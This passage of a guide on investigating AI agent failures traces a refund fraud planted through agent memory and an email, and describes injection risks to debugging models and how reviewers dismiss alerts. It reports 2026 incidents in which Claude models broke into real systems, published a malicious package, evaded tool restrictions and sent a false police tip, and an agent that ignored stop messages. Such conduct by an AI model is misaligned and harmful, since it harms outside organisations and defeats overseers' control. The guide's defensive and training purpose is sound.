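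AgentTriage chooses the last completed action, so it could overlook a fraudulent payment if the agent updated a database normally afterward. Ying and colleagues also point out that a reproducible diagnosis can still be wrong, because it can't include events that nobody recorded. AgentTracer can suggest links that the software never recorded, so it is better for finding leads, while AgentTriage is better for checking whether the records support a conclusion.

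### From Friday's refund to Monday's email

Neither method would solve the refund fraud without additions. AgentTracer examines the log of one user request, and Friday's log contains no malicious text from outside, only a customer's memory entry. Yao and colleagues describe an extension that finds the earlier session in which an agent wrote such an entry. It located the entry point in more than 85% of 45 cases, but they call the experiment exploratory and leave it out of their main results.

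Even with that extension, Monday's session would be a problem. AgentTracer assumes that an attacker can't alter the user's request, and the fraudster's email was the request. If the software accepts the email as the customer's, changing the account looks authorised. AgentTriage could connect the memory entry to the payment only if the software had recorded that the entry supplied the account number. It would also need a rule against paying into unconfirmed accounts. Without one, it would classify the payment as an authorised action.

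If the memory entry has identifiers, a person can trace the records from the payment back to the email. The records show a possible cause, which the person can test by replaying the run in an isolated copy of the system.

| Run to repeat | One change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Put the customer's confirmed account in the memory entry | The money goes to the customer |
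| Monday | Remove the sentence about the new account from the email | The orchestrator saves no account |
| Monday | Reword the delivery question but keep the account sentence | The orchestrator still saves the false account |
| Monday, then Friday | Require a signed-in customer to confirm any new account | No money goes to the false account |

The Friday replay would show that the memory entry determined where the money went, and the two Monday replays would link that entry to one sentence in the email. The last replay tests the repair. Each replay must be run enough times and compared with an unchanged version.

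If the results come out this way, the decisive step is the orchestrator's decision on Monday to save the account, because the payments agent had no duty to question the entry. If the payments agent's instructions had told it to confirm new accounts, the decisive step under Chen and colleagues' definition would be the check it missed in Friday's run. In either case, the fix is to make the software require confirmation.

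Replaying the run can't establish that the sender was a fraudster, because a real customer who had changed banks could have sent the same email, and the agents would have behaved identically. To find out, someone has to contact the customer through an address or phone number that was on file before Monday.

### When the debugger reads the attacker's text

Language models can read a long trace much faster than people can, but people still have to decide what each agent was supposed to do. For example, the shop may not have written down whether the payments agent should question a stored account, and nobody can work that out from the trace. It makes sense for a model to collect candidate steps and the supporting spans, and for a person to decide which duty an agent failed to carry out and approve the repair.

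A model that investigates an attack may follow the attacker's instructions, just as the original agent did, because the full prompts it needs for debugging contain the hostile email or web page. The danger is greater if the model can change code, delete memory entries or rerun tools with real credentials. AgentTracer has the same risk, because it uses a language model to interpret a log that can contain attackers' text.

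Text can mislead a debugger without giving it an order. Monday's email could have included the sentence "Your colleague confirmed this account with me by phone." A debugger that accepts this as fact would judge the payment legitimate. A filter for instructions would probably miss both the sentence and the false account. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a similar way.

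The safest arrangement limits what a deceived debugger can do. The debugger should work on a copy of the trace, with no access to the internet, live systems or real credentials. It can propose a change to the code or memory, but a separate process should apply it after a person has reviewed it. Replays need the same isolation because they feed the hostile text to an agent again.

Other measures make deception less likely. The software can label each passage with its recorded source, so that a claim in an outsider's email doesn't look like an entry from the shop's own records. A model may still ignore the label. The software can also require every statement in a diagnosis to cite a span, and check with ordinary code that the span exists and contains the stated value. For a claim about a phone call, the citation should lead to the shop's call records, not back to the email. A second model can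 examine only the tool calls and results, not the agent's stated reasoning, and a person can look into any disagreement.

A team can test its debugger by adding a misleading sentence to copies of old traces from failures whose causes it already knows. It runs the debugger many times on the original and altered traces and compares the diagnoses. If the added sentence often changes the diagnosis, the team should not let that debugger close a case on its own.

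## Responding to incidents and training the people responsible

Finding the cause of a fraudulent refund can take days, and the false account number stays in memory until someone removes it. The shop therefore has to contain the damage before it knows the cause.

### The refund fraud, step by step

Suppose the real customer writes a week after the payment to ask where the 240 euros are. The shop could respond in this order:

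1. Stop the dangerous action. The run that paid the fraudster ended long ago, so an employee blocks refunds to recently changed accounts and takes any such refunds out of the midnight queue. The agents can go on answering questions about delivery. Someone also asks the bank to recall the payment, which is more likely to work if the bank hears about it early.
2. Revoke credentials. Nobody stole the payments agent's credential, but the agent could use it to pay the fraudster again by some route that the block missed. The team withdraws it and later issues one with narrower rights. It also replaces any password or token that turns up in a prompt or a handoff.
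3. Preserve the trace. The team copies both traces, Monday's email, every version of memory entry 5512, the list of runs that read it, and the exact versions of the model, prompts and tools. It also suspends automatic deletion of logs.
4. Quarantine the memory. Searches stop returning entry 5512 and Friday's note about a successful refund, but investigators can still read both. The team then ends every open session that has already retrieved the account number, because quarantining an entry doesn't remove it from a conversation that already includes it.
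5. Find other affected runs. The team searches for other payments to the same account, other messages from the same sender, and other customers whose bank details changed after an unverified email.
6. Notify. An employee calls the customer on a number that was on file before Monday. If the case counts as a personal data breach, EU law generally gives the shop 72 hours from learning of it to tell the data protection authority. An outsider's change to someone's bank details may count even if the outsider read nothing.
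7. Repair. The shop pays the customer, corrects the memory and makes the software require a signed-in confirmation for new accounts.
8. Add a regression test that runs both Monday's and Friday's sessions.

Some of these steps can conflict. Shutting down an agent's process may erase session state that the software hasn't saved, so it is better to cut off the agent's tools and pause it, if the system allows it. If money is still leaving and only a shutdown will stop it, the team should shut the agent down even if that destroys evidence. The team should also call the customer on the first day, without waiting for the full search, even though it may find more victims later.

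Most of this would be familiar from any software outage, but an agent system makes several steps harder. When a new release charges customers twice, engineers can usually restore the previous release, but here last month's code would read the same false entry and pay the same account. Restoring the whole memory from before Monday would remove the false entry, but also every genuine change customers have made since.

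An agent may also keep acting while people respond. Summer Yue sent three messages telling an OpenClaw agent to stop deleting emails, and none worked. The stop control therefore has to be outside the model, for example at the gateway that passes on tool calls, and staff should practise using it. In the first hour, the team usually doesn't know whether it is dealing with an attack, a fault or an overstep, but it can still take the first three steps because they make sense in all three cases.

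### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 with enough dates to measure how long some of these steps took. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's later posts, and press reports about the tip to the police.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a cybersecurity test |
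| From April | Three other Claude models do the same in separate tests |
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to search its own transcripts and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | It identifies three incidents |
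| July 27 | It notifies Irregular, the company that built the tests, and contacts the three affected organisations |
| July 30 | It publishes the three incidents |
| August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute reports a separate incident from its own tests |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| August 31 | It describes new controls |
| September 9 | It discloses the January incident and revises its explanation of the others |
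| October 7 | It tells Philadelphia police about the tip |
| October 9 | It reports further unintended actions, including sensitive forms submitted on real websites |
| October 23 | It publishes an assessment of the UK incident |

In the tests that Irregular built, the model had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke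 into one company's application. In January, an early Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic learned of the first three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two organisations it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic didn't know its model had published it. Anthropic took one day to identify the incidents once it started searching, and three more to contact those affected. Nearly all the delay came before the search. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the January one went unnoticed for about seven months.

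Anthropic says that live monitoring, or checking every route to the internet before the tests began, would have revealed the problem sooner. Its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and afterward. A company that runs its own agents can schedule transcript searches in advance so that it doesn't depend on someone else's disclosure.

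Anthropic published its explanation of the attacks in July, before finishing the replay experiments that later undermined it. Waiting for the experiments before publishing anything would still have been a mistake, because the affected companies needed to know which credentials had leaked. In a first report, a team can state what happened and who was affected, and mark any explanation of the model's behavior as provisional.

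The UK incident had a different origin, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute allowed internet access as standard in such tests at the time but has since stopped.

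By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. METR, the evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and permission to question staff about confidential matters.

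### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in the tip form without a name or contact details. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

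The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter prevented a wasted investigation, but it also meant that nobody had a reason to ask where the tip came from.

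*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. The department publicly complained that it had heard nothing for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). That 81-day gap includes the time before Anthropic discovered the tip and any time it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a rule about who contacts outsiders and how soon would shorten the second. An incident report should therefore give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notification.

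The criticism is fair even though the tip did little harm. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," the department said in a statement. Only the recipient could check whether the tip had influenced a case, but it didn't know there was anything to check.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of actions. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. The forms included 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them, as Stan reports from the New York Times. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior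 much less severe than the break-ins.

No outsider had planted anything, so the tip was not an attack. If the model's prompt prohibited submitting real forms, the model overstepped. Otherwise, the assignment had an ordinary fault, because it sent an agent to random live websites without that rule. In either case, a guardrail could have let the agent fill in forms but not submit them.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests and is changing its training. It also briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. US officials then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Stan.

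### Test runs, internal runs and customers' agents

None of these incidents involved a customer's agent. In the cybersecurity tests, the models ran without the safeguards that accompany released models, and their prompts told them to break into something. The nine harmful runs out of 43 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would misbehave. Anthropic considers the behavior in the break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, which seems reasonable.

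The police tip is more relevant to an ordinary company. Nobody had told Haiku 4.5 to attack anything, and many businesses have agents that fill in web forms. An agent that registers products with suppliers could submit a false declaration in much the same way.

A response is also harder to organise when a customer runs the agent. In an internal test, the developer has the model, the prompts and the full transcript. In a live service, the customer may hold the trace while the model's supplier holds the request logs and a third company holds the tool's records. The shop can stop its agents on its own, but it can't make a supplier keep logs that are about to expire. Its contracts should specify an emergency contact, how long the supplier keeps records, how quickly it will hand them over, and which company notifies outsiders.

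### Why reviewers dismiss real alerts

All of these steps depend on someone taking the first alert seriously. In its August post, Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives. The flags concerned training environments (the tasks on which a model practises), not live runs. Monitors look for environments that are broken or let the model earn a reward by cheating. The dismissals left flawed environments in use for too long.

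Workload was probably one reason. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the monitors flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the environments' owners to make flags more precise.

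Reviewers also have a reason to dismiss live alerts because most are false alarms. If one alert in 1,000 is real, someone who closes every alert unread will be right 99.9% of the time. A manager who judges reviewers by speed or overall accuracy will reward this behavior. A better measure is the share of planted attacks that a reviewer escalates. If the shop plants 40 attacks over three months and the reviewers escalate 30, they catch 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

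A second person can look for real alerts that were closed by mistake by re-examining a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. Planted attacks don't reveal these mistakes. If reviewers dismissed 500 alerts and all 60 in the sample prove harmless, the true error rate could still be about 5%, or roughly 25 wrong dismissals.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason that someone else can check also helps. "The customer confirmed this account while signed in at 9:14" is a good reason to release a payment, because the record would not exist if a fraudster had only sent an email. "Customers often change banks" is a weak one, because it would be just as true if the request were fraudulent. Reviewers also need an option to mark a case as undetermined and keep the payment on hold, since otherwise they tend to dismiss cases that lack evidence.

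### What courses teach

SANS, a large security training company, offers *SEC546*, a five-day, instructor-led course on securing AI agents with 19 practical labs. It is for security specialists who know some Python and understand how language models call tools. Its published syllabus covers some of the skills needed for a case like the refund fraud better than others.

| Skill | Coverage in SEC546 |
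|---|---|
| Attack and prevention | Most of the course, including labs on guardrails, permissions and isolating tools |
| Recording and tracing | Part of a unit on observability and governance, and a lab on the provenance of dependencies, skills and prompts |
| Detection | A lab on poisoned context and altered tool responses, and a unit on rogue agents |
| Response | A lab on stopping an agent safely, and a final live exercise |
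| Evaluation | No unit of its own |
| Debugging | No unit of its own |

In the final exercise, students defend against a multi-stage compromise as it happens, which is good practice for containment. The memory lab is directly relevant to Monday's email. The observability unit includes a lab on enforcing policy, which is a different skill from reading a trace. Other units may cover some evaluation and debugging, since the course is also meant to teach students to validate guardrails. Graduates would probably still need more practice in estimating how often an agent fails, or in testing an explanation by replay.

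In OWASP's FinBot, a free practice application, the player acts as a vendor and tries to manipulate an agent that handles invoices. This is a quick way to learn that ordinary business language can redirect an agent. But a player who gets a false invoice approved already knows the cause, whereas an investigator has to find it in the records. A team could practice both skills by having one group attack FinBot and another work out what happened using only the logs.

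When an agent fails, the engineer who built it often investigates, rather than a security specialist. A small company may benefit more from giving that engineer a few hours of practice on the company's own traces than from sending one employee on a general course.

### An exercise with a seeded fault

The following exercise takes about 90 minutes and uses a copy of the refund service with invented customers and an imitation payment service. The instructor has introduced one fault. When the software summarizes a long conversation to shorten it, the summary omits the rule that refunds above 100 euros need a person's approval. The exercise also includes a false lead, a customer's email with a hidden instruction to approve all refunds at once.

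Trainees receive an alert about an unapproved refund of 310 euros, the trace of that run, the full prompt for each model call, and a searchable log of 400 other runs. These are the important parts of the trace:

| Span | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The orchestrator's prompt contains the approval rule |
| 11 | The orchestrator reads the email with the hidden instruction |
| 12 | The orchestrator asks for proof of return, as the policy requires |
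| 19 | The software replaces the conversation with a summary |
| 20 | The orchestrator, whose prompt no longer contains the rule, hands the refund to the payments agent |
| 24 | The payments agent pays 310 euros |

Trainees can request replays from span 19 with any change they choose. The instructor has prepared results for the most likely requests, each based on 20 reruns, and gives trainees only the results they ask for.

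| Change | Unapproved payments out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| A neutral sentence replaces the hidden instruction | 17 |
| The summary includes the approval rule | 0 |
| Both changes | 0 |

The hidden instruction was a real attempt at prompt injection, but the refund would almost certainly have gone out without it. The model didn't disobey the rule, because the rule was missing from its prompt. The failure was therefore an ordinary fault at span 19. A good answer still recommends blocking the sender. 20 reruns each are too few to rule out a small effect of the email, and a trainee who points this out has understood the results well.

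The trainees answer six questions in writing, for a total of 20 points.

| Question | Full answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What do you stop first? | Refunds above 100 euros, at the payment tool, without erasing the session | 3 |
| Was it an attack, a fault or an overstep? | A fault, because the rule was absent and the email made no clear difference | 4 |
| Which step caused it? | Span 19, with span 24 as its visible result | 4 |
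| Which other runs are affected? | The two others in the log that paid more than 100 euros after losing the rule | 3 |
| Which replay best tests your explanation? | Restore the rule and leave the email in place | 3 |
| How do you repair and retest the system? | Enforce the limit in the payment tool, then test a long conversation with and without approval | 3 |

A correct answer that cites no span or replay gets half the points, because it could be a lucky guess, which wouldn't help in the next incident. Two instructors grade the answers separately, then compare their grades. They also record how long the trainee takes to stop further payments, but they don't include it in the score because that would reward a trainee who shut everything down in the first minute.

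Before using the exercise, the instructor should ask an experienced colleague to solve it from the same evidence. If the colleague can't, the trace is probably missing something. Some versions should contain no fault, such as one in which a manager approved a 310-euro refund in another system. Otherwise trainees will learn to assume that every alert indicates a fault.

### Whether such training works

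A final exercise measures what people can do at the end of a course. To find out whether the course made them better at it, someone has to compare them with similar people who haven't taken it.

Researchers have made that comparison for phishing, the closest well-studied problem, and found little benefit from training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees assigned to receive training when they fell for a simulation had a failure rate only about 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none. People who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

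Most of the employees spent very little time on the training. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Staff also have to notice phishing in the middle of other work, while an investigator already has an alert and is looking for a cause. A week of practical labs could well have a larger effect than a web page that people close after a few seconds. But the phishing result is a good reason to measure the effect of agent security training instead of assuming it.

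To test the course, a company could choose at random which employees take it now and which take it later, then give both groups a new seeded exercise and have instructors grade the answers without knowing who is in which group. If 40% of untrained people find the right step and the course raises that to 70%, the trial needs about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have 80 people who investigate agent failures, but several could share the same exercises and pool their results.
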